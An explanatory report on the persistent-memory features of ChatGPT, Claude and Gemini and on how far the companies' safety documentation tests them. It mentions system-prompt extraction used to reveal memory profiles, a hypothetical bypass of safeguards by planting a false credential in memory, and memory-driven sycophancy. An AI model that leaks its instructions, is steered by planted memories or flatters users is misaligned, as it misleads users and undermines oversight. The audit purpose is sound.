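# Safety documentation for persistent memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 2024–2025

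## How chatbot memory works and which documents describe its risks

Persistent memory is information about a user that a chatbot stores and uses in later conversations. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT, Anthropic to Claude and Google to Gemini in 2024 and 2025. Before then, a user who wanted the chatbot to know about her job or diet had to type it in again in each new conversation.

Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a program that continues the text it receives. Memory adds notes about the user to that text, alongside the user's question. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model learned in training. The notes accumulate over months and differ from one account to the next. This matters for safety because the companies' published tests measure how a model responds to particular inputs. Someone auditing those tests would want to know whether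 the results still hold when the notes are included, and which of a company's documents to check for the answer.

### One fact, from a chat in March to an answer in June

A hypothetical user tells ChatGPT in March that she is a veterinary nurse. In June, she opens a new conversation and asks how much of a certain sedative is too much, without mentioning her job.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory stored the fact using a tool called "bio", which let the model write notes for later. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, published the tool's description after getting ChatGPT to print its system prompt, the instructions or background text that the model reads before the user's first message. In March, the model sends the tool a short sentence such as "The user is a veterinary nurse." OpenAI's servers keep the sentence, with a date, outside the model.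 In June, the software copies the whole list of notes into the new conversation's system prompt, under the heading "Model Set Context". The model then writes its answer from a text that contains both the question about the sedative and the note about her job.

With the note in memory, the chatbot may discuss doses for dogs in more clinical detail than it would give a stranger, or its answer may not change. The design alone doesn't show which will happen, so someone has to run the question with and without the note. Testing the model with only the question is informative, but it doesn't measure how the chatbot behaves in a memory-enabled state, with memory switched on and already filled, which is how the nurse uses it.

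### ChatGPT: a list of notes, then a profile

OpenAI calls the notes on that list saved memories. Users can read them in the settings and delete them one by one. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post on the feature's history, describes two weaknesses. The model wrote a note only when the conversation contained a strong cue, and notes went stale. Shlok Khemani (2026), in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, gives an example of a stale note from his own account. A note that he was going to Bengaluru was still being added to every conversation when he was in San Francisco.

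In April 2025 OpenAI added chat-history memory, which automatically draws on past conversations. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, reads many of them and writes up what seems useful about the user. The nurse no longer has to ask ChatGPT to remember something or give a cue that triggers a note. ChatGPT may remember a night shift at the clinic from a passing remark.

OpenAI did not show users the resulting profile, so the known details of its form in 2025 come from outsiders who prompted ChatGPT to print it. In Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger listed the sections he found in the system prompt that spring. Besides the saved memories, they included notes on how the user likes answers laid out, highlights of past topics, "insights" such as the user's name, city and profession, and a record of what the user had typed, without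 ChatGPT's replies, in about forty recent conversations. The last section contained account data, including the average length of the user's messages and whether the screen was in dark mode.

Rehberger warned that parts of the chatbot's printout of its own instructions might be invented, and he found one invention, a mention of three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. He checked the rest against a second account. Khemani, working separately, also found a dense profile written in the background, with 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The outline therefore looks reliable, but finer points, such as Khemani's estimate that the profile updates every few days, are one person's observations of a product that keeps changing.

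The profile can also record a possibility the user asked about as a fact, an error that a list of explicit requests mostly avoids. Khemani had used ChatGPT to choose between a trip to Thailand and one to Turkey. He went to Thailand, but his profile recorded both trips, on overlapping dates. Similarly, a user who once asked about retraining as a veterinary nurse could end up with a profile that lists her as one, and in 2025 she had no settings page where she could check.

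The profile shapes a conversation, which then supplies material for the next version of the profile. Khemani calls this continual learning outside the weights. For an auditor, it means that the system users talk to keeps changing after release, even if the company never updates the model.

In June 2026 OpenAI gave users a memory summary that they can read and correct, but it reveals less than it might seem to. Khemani points out that a model condenses the summary from a profile that a model had already condensed from the conversations. OpenAI confirms on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may leave out details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

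### Claude: search first, a summary later

Anthropic's first version of Claude's memory, from August 2025, had no user profile or list of facts. In *Claude Memory*, Willison (2025) had Claude list its tools and found two for retrieving past conversations, one that searches them by topic and one that fetches recent ones. Every conversation started blank, and users could see on screen when Claude ran a search.

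Nothing about the veterinary nurse's job reaches the model in June unless it searches for it, and a question about a sedative is unlikely to prompt a search. A safety test run on a fresh conversation would therefore produce responses close to the ones she gets, though it might not if the model had ChatGPT's profile of her.

That lasted about a month, until Anthropic added a memory summary for business customers in September 2025, described in its *Bringing memory to teams at work*. This is chat-history memory broadly like ChatGPT's, except that users could read and edit the text in their settings from the start. Khemani measured the summary at about 1,000 tokens of ordinary sentences. Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, explains that this older design produces a new synthesis every 24 hours, which then supplies context for each new conversation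 outside a project.

Projects are workspaces in which users group related chats. Each originally had a separate memory, and Anthropic's launch post called these boundaries "a safety guardrail that keeps sensitive conversations contained". In August 2026 the company replaced the daily summary with short topic files that Claude writes during the chat. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic promises that users can open every file. An earlier version of the help page for this design still described a separate memory for each project. According to the current version, Claude also uses a user's general memory inside a project and can bring up a project's memory in chats outside it, unless the user turns off "Use account memory". The 2025 description of the guardrail is therefore no longer accurate for the product in late 2026.

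### Gemini: saved information and past chats

Gemini also has a list that works much like ChatGPT's saved memories. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users can type a fact into the settings or ask Gemini in a chat to remember it, and can edit or delete it afterwards. When Gemini uses the list, a "Your saved info" label usually appears under the answer, though Google says the label sometimes appears by mistake.

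Gemini began learning from past chats in August 2025, with the feature on by default. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of a user who discusses a comic book and later gets a birthday party planned around a favourite character. The post doesn't explain how Gemini stores such details or how they reach the model. Khemani partly fills this gap, reporting that Gemini, too, keeps a running profile, with the times each entry was created and last updated.

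Google explained more of the mechanism in January 2026, when it connected Gemini to Gmail, Photos and other services under the name Personal Intelligence. Srinivasan Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that the model searches for personal details relevant to the question, and the system then condenses the results to fit the space the model can read, a step Google calls context packing. Past chats are one source among several. Venkatachary acknowledges that the system may mistake a family member's tastes for the user's, or assume that someone attended an event because a confirmation email exists, and that it sometimes overlooks a correction. These errors are of the same kind as the Thailand-and-Turkey problem, but they can arise from more sources.

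9to5Google (2026) noted in February that users could ask Gemini in a follow-up whether it had used anything from past chats. This check relies on Gemini's own account of what it used. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a memory summary users can read and edit began rolling out only in November 2026.

To reproduce the nurse's June conversation faithfully, an outside tester needs the exact text that the model received. This is nearly possible for saved memories, because users can see the list. The only way to get ChatGPT's 2025 profile was to trick the chatbot into revealing it, and the tester couldn't confirm that the output was accurate. The companies have the exact text, so their own documents are a good place to look for test results.

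### Four things that go by the name "memory"

The word "memory" appears often in those documents, but much of the time it refers to something other than the consumer feature described above. In that feature, the company's own software gathers and inserts notes about a person.

Anthropic's documentation describes its memory tool for developers as a folder in which Claude can create, read, change and delete files that persist between sessions. The developer keeps the folder on their own computers and decides what belongs in it. When the tool is on, Anthropic adds an instruction for the model to check the folder before doing anything else. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* gives a comparable recipe, in which a developer's program collects notes during a run, merges them with older notes at the end while removing duplicates and resolving conflicts, and inserts the result at the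 start of the next run. This process resembles dreaming, and a developer could use it to profile customers, but it is separate from the system inside ChatGPT, so test results for one don't establish how the other behaves.

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a long task, may also keep working files, either through the memory tool or in an ordinary folder. Anthropic's documentation describes an agent reorganising a large codebase. Before old results are removed from its context, the agent writes a summary of its changes to a progress file, which it consults later. Such files usually concern the task and need not contain anything about the user's identity or beliefs.

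A long context window is also different from persistent memory. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, which Venkatachary gives as a million tokens for Gemini 3. It determines how much of the current conversation the model can use. A new conversation starts with an empty window, except for whatever the memory feature adds. Company tests of whether a model behaves well in very long conversations, or performs better with a memory folder, are therefore useful, but they don't cover a short question from a user whose profile is already full.

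### Where a company would report a test

Information about these features is spread across several kinds of document. A launch post explains what a feature is good for. It may also include evaluations, but those in OpenAI's dreaming post cover only usefulness, testing whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. A help page covers settings, deletion and who has access. Companies rewrite help pages without much notice, as happened with Claude's projects, so the 2025 wording may be gone when someone checks.

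Developers normally report safety results in a system card, which describes a model's safety tests and is published at release. Google calls its equivalent a model card. Memory is a feature of the product rather than the model, so a company can add or rebuild it between model releases, when there is no new model for a system card to describe. A post-mortem is a company's account of something that went wrong after release. It can show which tests the company had or hadn't run beforehand, but only for failures that the company chose to explain in public.

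If none of these documents mentions a test with memory on, the company published no such test, though it may have run one privately.

System cards report two relevant kinds of test. A dangerous-capability test examines whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, testers might ask it to solve problems that arise when a laboratory procedure with a virus fails, then compare its solutions with those of trained biologists. A propensity test examines what a model tends to do. For example, testers ask a factual question, have the user insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in. This measures sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

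Memory probably affects a model's tendencies more than its dangerous capabilities, because tendencies depend much more on who the model is addressing. Stored personal details are unlikely to teach a model virology, although notes could carry a harmful project from one session to the next, and a stored claim to be a nurse might make the model less likely to refuse a request. A profile that records a user's opinions, her loneliness and her dislike of being contradicted changes the model's input, so one would expect more flattery when she asks a question than when a stranger asks the same one.

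## Matching each memory release to its safety statement

Because memory often changes between system cards, the launch post is usually the first place to look for a statement on its risks. An auditor can start by listing each release alongside whatever the company published about safety at the time. Small releases belong on the list too, because a company may use two lines of release notes to announce that a feature a few subscribers had chosen to turn on is now on for everyone, which raises more concerns.

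### Thirteen releases in two years

Most of the dates below come from the companies' own logs: OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's *Release updates*. Two posts by Dave Citron, a senior director of product management for the Gemini app, add detail on who had access. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced that Gemini could recall old conversations. *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025) announced a version of Gemini that draws on a user's Google searches. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* details who received the August 2025 release.

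Plus and Pro are paid ChatGPT plans for individuals. The equivalent Claude plans are Pro and Max, and Google's was Gemini Advanced. Team, Enterprise and Edu plans are for organisations. "Europe" means roughly the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. "Controls only" means the company described settings, such as a way to turn memory off or delete it, and reported no safety test.

| Date | Release | Who got it | Default | Safety statement at launch |
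|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Feb 2024 | ChatGPT saved memories (trial) | A small share of free and Plus users | Not stated; users could turn it off | Steps under way on biases and sensitive data |
| 29 Apr 2024 | ChatGPT saved memories | Plus users outside Europe and Korea | Not stated; users could turn it off | Controls only |
| 5 Sep 2024 | ChatGPT saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users | Not stated; users could turn it off | Controls only |
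| 10 Apr 2025 | ChatGPT chat-history memory | Plus and Pro users | On for anyone with memory on | Controls only |
| 8 May 2025 | ChatGPT chat-history memory | Plus and Pro users in Europe | Off | Controls only |
| 3 Jun 2025 | ChatGPT chat-history memory (lighter version) | Free users | On for anyone with memory on; opt-in in Europe | Controls only |
| 11 Aug 2025 | Claude past-chat search | Max, Team and Enterprise users | Runs when a user asks | None |
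| 11 and 18 Sep 2025 | Claude memory summary | Team users, then Enterprise | Optional; users enable it in settings | "New safety considerations"; a promise to keep testing |
| 23 Oct 2025 | Claude memory summary | Max users, then Pro over two weeks | Users enable it in settings | Completed tests, three risks named |
| 19 Nov 2024 | Gemini saved information | Gemini Advanced users, in English | Stores what a user asks it to | Controls only |
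| 12 Feb 2025 | Gemini recall of past chats | Gemini Advanced users, in English | Works when a user asks | Controls only |
| 13 Mar 2025 | Gemini personalization from Search history (experimental); saved information for more users | Adults in most countries, not Europe, for personalization | Opt-in | Controls only |
| 13 Aug 2025 | Gemini memory of past chats | Free and paid users in some countries | On | Controls only |

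Only one of the thirteen releases, Claude's in October 2025, came with a report of completed safety tests. For ten of the others, the companies either described settings or published no statement.

The sources give different dates for a few releases. OpenAI's history of the feature dates the launch to April 2024, when Plus users outside Europe and Korea got it. The February trial matters more to an auditor because OpenAI's only safety paragraph dates from then. Citron's post on past chats is dated a day after the entry in Google's log. Anthropic announced memory for Team and Enterprise customers together, but its release notes date the Enterprise launch a week after the Team launch.

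It is harder to establish who got Gemini's August 2025 release, because the sources conflict. 9to5Google reported that it went to free and paid users. Google's 2026 post for Canadian readers, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, describes it as a setting the company had launched for "our paid subscribers" the year before. Access may have differed by country. Google's original announcement limited the feature to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to "select countries", and did not mention a subscription.

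### How memory became the default

Between 2024 and 2025, memory went from opt-in to opt-out, most clearly in Gemini. In November 2024, subscribers had to tell Gemini what to remember, and in February 2025 they had to ask it to look back at an old chat. From August 2025, it learned from past chats automatically. Citron had promised in March that past-chat recall would reach all users within weeks, but in August 9to5Google still described the older version as a subscriber feature. Free users who got the August release may therefore have gone straight from no recall to automatic recall.

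When ChatGPT's chat-history memory reached Europe in May 2025, it was off by default, and users on paid plans had to turn on "Reference chat history" before ChatGPT would use their old conversations. Outside Europe, users on the same plans who already had memory on got the feature automatically. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference in its notes, though European privacy law is the obvious guess. The European release shows that OpenAI could ship the feature turned off, but it chose not to do so elsewhere.

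A safety statement matters more when memory is on by default. People who turn memory on themselves have at least been told that it exists, but many who get it through an automatic upgrade haven't thought about it, so they depend more on the company having checked how the system behaves with memory on.

A list of memory releases compiled only from announcements with "memory" in the title would miss some changes. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT use memories when it writes search queries for outside search providers. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and among other changes adjusted when the model saves memories. OpenAI withdrew that update four days later because the model had become sycophantic. The release notes describe each memory change in a sentence or two and don't mention tests on memory.

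### Seven questions for a testing claim

"We tested memory for safety" could describe a year of work or an afternoon's. Seven questions separate the two:

1. Which configuration? The answer should cover the model, the memory design and what the memory contained. A test on an account with an empty profile adds little to a test with memory off.
2. Which risks? "Safety" can mean privacy, flattery, self-harm, bias or help with weapons, and a test for one is no evidence about the rest.
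3. What method? Testers might ask fixed questions with and without a stored profile, or spend weeks trying to lead the chatbot astray. Fixed questions give cleaner comparisons, while long trials are more likely to turn up problems nobody thought of.
4. How many cases?
5. What result? The most useful figure is a failure rate with memory on, next to the rate for the same questions with memory off.
6. What did the company change, and did it run the test again afterwards?
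7. Who did the testing? It could be the team that built the feature, another team in the company or outsiders.

Ten test conversations are enough to find a problem but too few to show that it is rare. If the true failure rate were 26%, testers would still see no failures in ten conversations about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard they can't rule out a rate that high. With a thousand conversations and no failures, the limit falls to about 0.3%. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.3% of them would be a large number of people.

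A launch post is a marketing page for people who want to know what a new feature does, so no one should expect it to answer all seven questions. But it could link to a technical report in one line, and companies regularly publish such reports for models.

### Anthropic's October 2025 statement

When Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers on 23 October 2025, it added an update to the top of its September post and retitled the page *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025). The post is the most informative of the launch statements, although it describes the testing in only three sentences. It reports that Anthropic ran "extensive safety testing across sensitive wellbeing-related topics and edge cases", found areas where Claude's responses "needed refinement", and made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions".

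Anthropic gave the best account of which risks it tested for. It asked whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations, lead to over-accommodation, or enable attempts to bypass its safeguards. It didn't define these risks or give examples, so what follows is guesswork. Memory might reinforce a harmful pattern if a user mentions skipping meals, the summary records it as a habit, and Claude treats it as normal in the next conversation. Over-accommodation sounds close to sycophancy. For example, Claude might go easy on a business plan that will lose a user her savings because memory includes a note that she dislikes criticism. Someone trying to bypass safeguards might get a false credential saved in memory, such as a job in toxicology, and weeks later ask a question that Claude would otherwise refuse to answer.

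These risks are well chosen because each depends on something carrying over between conversations. A standard test that starts from a blank conversation would probably miss all three. The word "including" before the list suggests that Anthropic looked at other risks too.

The configuration is much less clear, because Anthropic didn't name the model or explain what was in the test accounts' memory. It had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October, eight days before the rollout, but didn't say whether it tested either. Testers could have pasted in a made-up memory summary or let one build up over weeks of conversation. The second would be a far more convincing test for harmful patterns, since the worry is that small distortions reinforce each other.

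The statement contains no detail on method beyond the word "extensive", and no number of cases. It gives only a partial account of the results. If Claude's responses "needed refinement", some of them must have been bad enough to fix. Companies don't often volunteer that in a product announcement, and it makes the claim more believable than a report of no problems would have been. It also supports the idea that memory changes Claude's behaviour enough to need its own tests. But the problem could have appeared in one conversation in five or one in five thousand, and the first would be much more concerning.

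Anthropic described faults in Claude's responses but said it had adjusted how memory functions. It may have left the model alone and changed what the memory summary keeps, how the summary is phrased, or the instructions that come with it. That would be a sensible way to fix a problem that only appears when the summary is present, but it would also tie the fix to that version of the memory system. Without knowing what the fix was, outsiders can't check whether it survived the next redesign. The phrase "these iterations" suggests that Anthropic tested again after making changes, though the company didn't say so explicitly.

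As for who tested, the only answer is "we". Anthropic mentioned no outside testers.

Axios made Anthropic's claim sound stronger than it was. Its article *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* said the company had run the tests "to confirm that memory wouldn't reinforce harmful patterns", which would lead readers to think Claude had passed. Anthropic had written that it tested whether memory could reinforce such patterns, found problems and made repairs, though the effect of those repairs is unknown.

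In September, Anthropic described a feature built for work that avoided sensitive topics, and promised to "continue to evaluate and test how memory works" before offering it more widely. Six weeks later, it offered memory to people who use Claude in their private lives, and its October statement reported tests on wellbeing. Anthropic therefore kept its promise at least once, and it seems to have recognized that a new group of users brought new risks. Auditors can check whether it keeps the promise at each later expansion.

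### OpenAI in February 2024 and Google in August 2025

OpenAI's statement, in its launch post of 13 February 2024, is older and less detailed. The company acknowledged that memory raises additional privacy and safety considerations. It said it was "taking steps to assess and mitigate biases" and steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked it to.

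This statement describes work in progress, so it hardly counts as a testing claim. It mentions one risk that a test could measure, bias. OpenAI could test for it by storing the fact that a user is a woman, asking for career advice, and comparing the answer with one given to a man. It may have done this, but the post includes no method, number of cases or result. The rule about sensitive details partly answers the question of what the company changed, but it is a design decision that the post doesn't tie to a test finding. The configuration is easy to work out because only saved memories existed then.

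The February release was a trial, and OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to learn how useful it is". When memory reached free and business users in September 2024, OpenAI had a good opportunity to report more of what it had learned. It did say that, based on feedback, ChatGPT would now show a notice whenever it updated its memories, a worthwhile change that lets users catch errors as they happen. But it published nothing alongside this change on whether the trial had turned up biased answers.

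OpenAI added the updates of September 2024, April 2025 and June 2025 to the top of the same page, above the original text. Readers today see chat-history memory first and reach the safety paragraph near the end. That paragraph is mostly about which facts ChatGPT should remember, a focus that suits a list of notes much better than a profile written in the background. In April 2025 OpenAI explained how to turn the new system off and how to ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but it didn't revisit the risks, even though the new system drew on far more personal information than the old one.

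The checklist can't be applied to Google's August 2025 post, because Google didn't claim to have tested memory for safety. The post is about privacy and control. Users could turn off the past-chats setting, delete conversations, or open a Temporary Chat, which Google keeps for up to 72 hours and doesn't use to personalise later answers. Google said it had the feature on by default to make responses more relevant.

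Google's user controls are a safety measure to some extent. A user who discusses a divorce in a Temporary Chat keeps it out of her profile, and a user without a profile can't have her answers distorted by one. But controls only help people who know that something is wrong. Someone whose chatbot has slowly become more agreeable may not notice, or may notice and like it. Detecting that kind of harm requires measuring the chatbot's behaviour across many users, and the company is in the best position to do that.

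Google had been more cautious in March, when it let Gemini draw on Search history. According to Citron, Gemini would ask permission before connecting, show a banner with a link to disconnect, and be able to show which sources it had used for an answer. Google had also given the feature to testers before launch, and the finding it chose to publish was about usefulness. Citron reported that early testers had found the feature helpful for brainstorming and recommendations.

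### OpenAI's 2026 evaluations

In June 2026 OpenAI published the kind of measurements the earlier posts lacked, but again they were about usefulness. The evaluation section of its post on dreaming compares three systems: saved memories as of 2024, saved memories plus the first version of dreaming in 2025, and the rebuilt version of dreaming in 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reported most of the figures from OpenAI's charts. The 2025 figure for preferences comes from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*. The 2024 figure for keeping up with time is the least certain number here because its only source is a minor site, AI Tool Briefing, in *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*.

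| What OpenAI measured | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follows the user's preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Keeps up with the passage of time | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

For the first measure, OpenAI gives the model a question that requires a fact about the user, and scores whether the answer uses that fact correctly. In its example, a diver asks what she needs to buy to get automatic flash exposure on her underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives her a general shopping list and leaves her to check what fits, while with memory it uses the details of her camera, housing and flashes to recommend a particular part. The second measure checks, for instance, that ChatGPT offers vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and the third that it doesn't recommend restaurants in Singapore to someone who has already flown home.

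This OpenAI publication answers the seven questions better than any safety statement from the three companies' launches. OpenAI named the configurations, explained what counts as success and charted results for three generations of the system. It didn't give the number of test cases or use outside testers, but the results are still informative. For example, the 2025 version, which millions of people received automatically, failed almost half of the time-related tests.

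The same method would work for testing safety with almost no changes. OpenAI already had accounts with filled memories, a way to run one question through different memory systems, and a way to score the answers. It also published answers with and without memory to the camera question and to one about a trip to Singapore. To test for sycophancy, it could replace the camera question with a user's bad business plan and score whether ChatGPT points out the flaw. OpenAI may have done this without publishing the results, but technical difficulty is a poor explanation for why it published no figures.

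None of the three published measures would fall if memory made ChatGPT more flattering, and the one for preferences might rise. OpenAI counts instructions about how ChatGPT should respond as preferences, and gives the example "don't bring up Stan again." Following that instruction is considerate if Stan is an ex-boyfriend, but it's less clear that ChatGPT should follow it if Stan is the doctor who told the user to stop drinking. A test that rewards the model for following preferences needs a second test for cases where it shouldn't, and OpenAI didn't publish one.

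Some failures of usefulness are also safety problems. If a quarter of time-dependent answers are wrong, most of the errors will be minor, such as bad dinner recommendations, but an outdated profile entry about a pregnancy or a course of medication could lead to bad medical advice. OpenAI gave only an overall score, which does not separate harmless errors from serious ones.

OpenAI released the new system first to Plus and Pro users in the US and doubled the memory capacity of those plans. It said it could now offer dreaming to free users because it had cut the computing cost to about a fifth and had a version that "meets our quality bar". The post doesn't specify whether the bar includes anything besides the three measures.

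### Wider releases of Gemini and Claude in 2026

In 2026, Google extended past-chat memory to all users in Canada, with the setting on by default. Google repeated much of its 2025 announcement, including the example of a comic-book birthday party and the instructions for turning the feature off, and again reported no safety tests.

The question of configuration became harder to answer in March 2026, when Google invited users to bring their memories and chat history from other chatbots into Gemini (*Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop*, 2026). Anthropic also offers imports. A Gemini profile may now contain entries that ChatGPT wrote, including mistakes. If ChatGPT had recorded both the trip Khemani took and the one he only considered, Gemini could import the error and have no conversation of its own to check it against. Tests on profiles that Gemini built itself wouldn't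 cover imported errors.

Of the three companies, Anthropic changed its memory feature the most after testing it. It gave free users memory on 2 March 2026, and the entry in its release notes contains no statement about testing. It began moving away from the daily summary on 10 July, some weeks before the August post about the new design. A remark can now affect the next conversation immediately, which is relevant to the concern that memory and conversation reinforce each other.

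On 25 August Anthropic merged the memory of Claude's chat with that of Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork can run scheduled tasks in the cloud while the user's devices are off. If a wrong memory affects an answer in chat, the user may notice the error when reading the reply. In Cowork, the same error could end up in a budget or report before anyone checks it. Information from Cowork also carries back into chat. Anthropic's announcement covers user controls and the default exclusion of sensitive topics, but it doesn't mention any safety tests of the combined system.

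By then memory was on by default for free, Pro and Max users. The October 2025 statement covered paying subscribers who had turned memory on in their settings and whose daily summary was used only in chat.

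## Checking whether dangerous-capability tests had memory on

System cards usually have a separate chapter on dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's cards are a good place to start because they follow much the same plan for each model and describe how the company ran most of its tests.

OpenAI organises the chapter around its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. When a model reaches the High level in one of them, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. Since April 2025 the framework has covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve AI.

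### What would count as a memory-on test

To cover memory, testers would have to fill it with realistic content, make sure the model could read it, and repeat the test without that content.

Realistic content could be an ordinary profile, such as the veterinary nurse's job, diet and night shifts. A profile built up over weeks of conversations about a single project would make a tougher test. It would show whether memory lets someone resume difficult work where they stopped, with a model that has a record of what they tried.

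Tests may run without memory even when the product has it. Outside testers often use the API, the interface for developers, which doesn't include ChatGPT's profile of a user.

In the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compares their scores with and without web browsing on multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. Browsing raised the score of the release version of o3 by 7% and did not change o4-mini's. If OpenAI ran the same comparison with and without a filled memory, an auditor could see whether memory affects the scores.

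### How OpenAI looks for the most a model can do

In a capability test, testers try to find the upper end of what a model can do, so they give it advantages that ordinary users don't have.

One advantage is a helpful-only version, which OpenAI trains to answer requests even when they are unsafe. Without it, a low score on questions about weapons could mean either that the model doesn't know the answers or that it refuses to give them. In its GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model scored 59% on questions about one stage of creating a biological threat before the company added safety measures. The finished model scored 0% because it refused to answer.

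Testers also add tools and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it act on its own output. For hacking tests, OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common attack tools and a way to run commands. The model tries capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

OpenAI's usual measure, pass@12, counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt therefore has a 72% chance of solving the challenge by this measure, if the attempts are independent. The same model would seem close to useless to a user, because it fails nine times out of ten.

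OpenAI also built a simulated network belonging to a small online shop and asked o3 and o4-mini to steal its data. It ran the test with browsing on and off, with and without refusals, and with three levels of help (the goal alone, a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution), but it did not vary memory. Both models succeeded only when they had the code.

Even with these advantages, OpenAI warns that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". The warning appears in the capability chapter of its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a model that browses the web and runs code for a user. OpenAI adds that further training, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or different scaffolding could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers saw. It uses nearly the same words in the system cards for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.

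OpenAI's own results support the caveat. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at a fairly simple exercise in taking over a small network. OpenAI gave it 30 attempts the next month, and it succeeded once, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If its true success rate was about one in 30, it would fail all 16 attempts more often than not.

Changes to the product can also affect scores. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing ChatGPT agent through the ChatGPT website when the agent's behaviour apparently changed. It had been doing long chains of searches and reasoning, but began answering after a single short step, often about 15 seconds long. On two sets of biology questions, its scores fell below o3's. SecureBio could spot the problem because the agent's behaviour was visible, but a change to a background memory profile would be much harder to notice.

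Memory could count as scaffolding, so the caveat covers it in principle. OpenAI never claimed that its scores were the highest a memory-equipped model could reach. But the caveat is too general to show whether memory would raise those scores, or by how much.

### What a search for "memory" turns up

At least some ChatGPT users had the saved-memories feature before OpenAI published any of the five cards checked here. No capability chapter in these cards contains a result that OpenAI describes as coming from a model with persistent memory on.

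| Card | How OpenAI set up capability tests | Where memory comes up | Capability result with memory on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | A version trained not to refuse; hacking tools; 10 attempts per challenge | In a discussion of emotional reliance | None |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Versions with and without safety measures; hacking tools; 12 attempts | No mention found | None |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Helpful-only versions; browsing on and off; hints; 12 attempts | In a list of tools in the introduction | None |
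| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Helpful-only version; browsing; hints; 12 attempts | Among safeguards against prompt injection | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Helpful-only version; longer answers than the API allowed; hints; 12 attempts | No mention found | None |

All three mentions refer to the consumer memory feature, or something very like it, rather than to a developer's memory tool, an agent's working files or a long context window. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that storing and "remembering" details about a user could make the product compelling and also create a potential for dependence. This concern is about how people come to relate to a chatbot. The weapons and hacking tests are in another chapter, which doesn't discuss memory.

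The most striking gap is in the o3 card, which introduces memory as one of the models' tools but doesn't treat it in the capability chapter as it treats browsing. In the introduction, OpenAI describes the models as combining reasoning with "full tool capabilities" and lists memory alongside browsing, Python, image analysis, canvas and automations. Canvas and automations are ChatGPT features, so "memory" almost certainly means ChatGPT's memory. The card came out on 16 April 2025, six days after chat-history memory reached paying users.

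OpenAI had a good reason to pay more attention to browsing than to memory. A model with web access can look up the answers to a published test, which inflates its score, and OpenAI devoted several paragraphs to this problem. Memory poses no such obvious threat to the tests' validity, because a user's stored notes are very unlikely to contain the answers. The difference in treatment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI overlooked memory.

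The only mention of memory in the ChatGPT agent card is that OpenAI switched it off for the launch. Nobody could use the agent with memory on, so it is reasonable that the card doesn't include a capability test of that setup. The missing test becomes a problem if later cards rely on the agent's results for products that have memory.

Two of the cards describe testing inside the product. In the last of four rounds of testing for GPT-4o, outside experts used the full iPhone app. For GPT-5, OpenAI ran some of its red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, within ChatGPT. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5 across all its campaigns. Some of them may have had memory on, in which case their profiles would have filled up with their own earlier attacks. OpenAI doesn't state the memory setting for either model, so an auditor can't tell whether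 these sessions covered memory.

### Persuasion, the category that memory would affect most

Until early 2025, OpenAI's framework also treated persuasion as a dangerous capability. Persuasion seems the category most likely to depend on memory, since knowing about a person makes it easier to persuade them.

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice mode was in a study of more than 3,800 Americans, some of whom listened to an audio clip while others had a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human. When OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen to 0.8%. This follow-up measured whether changes of opinion lasted, but not how persuasive a chatbot can be when it talks to the same person again with notes on what changed their mind last time.

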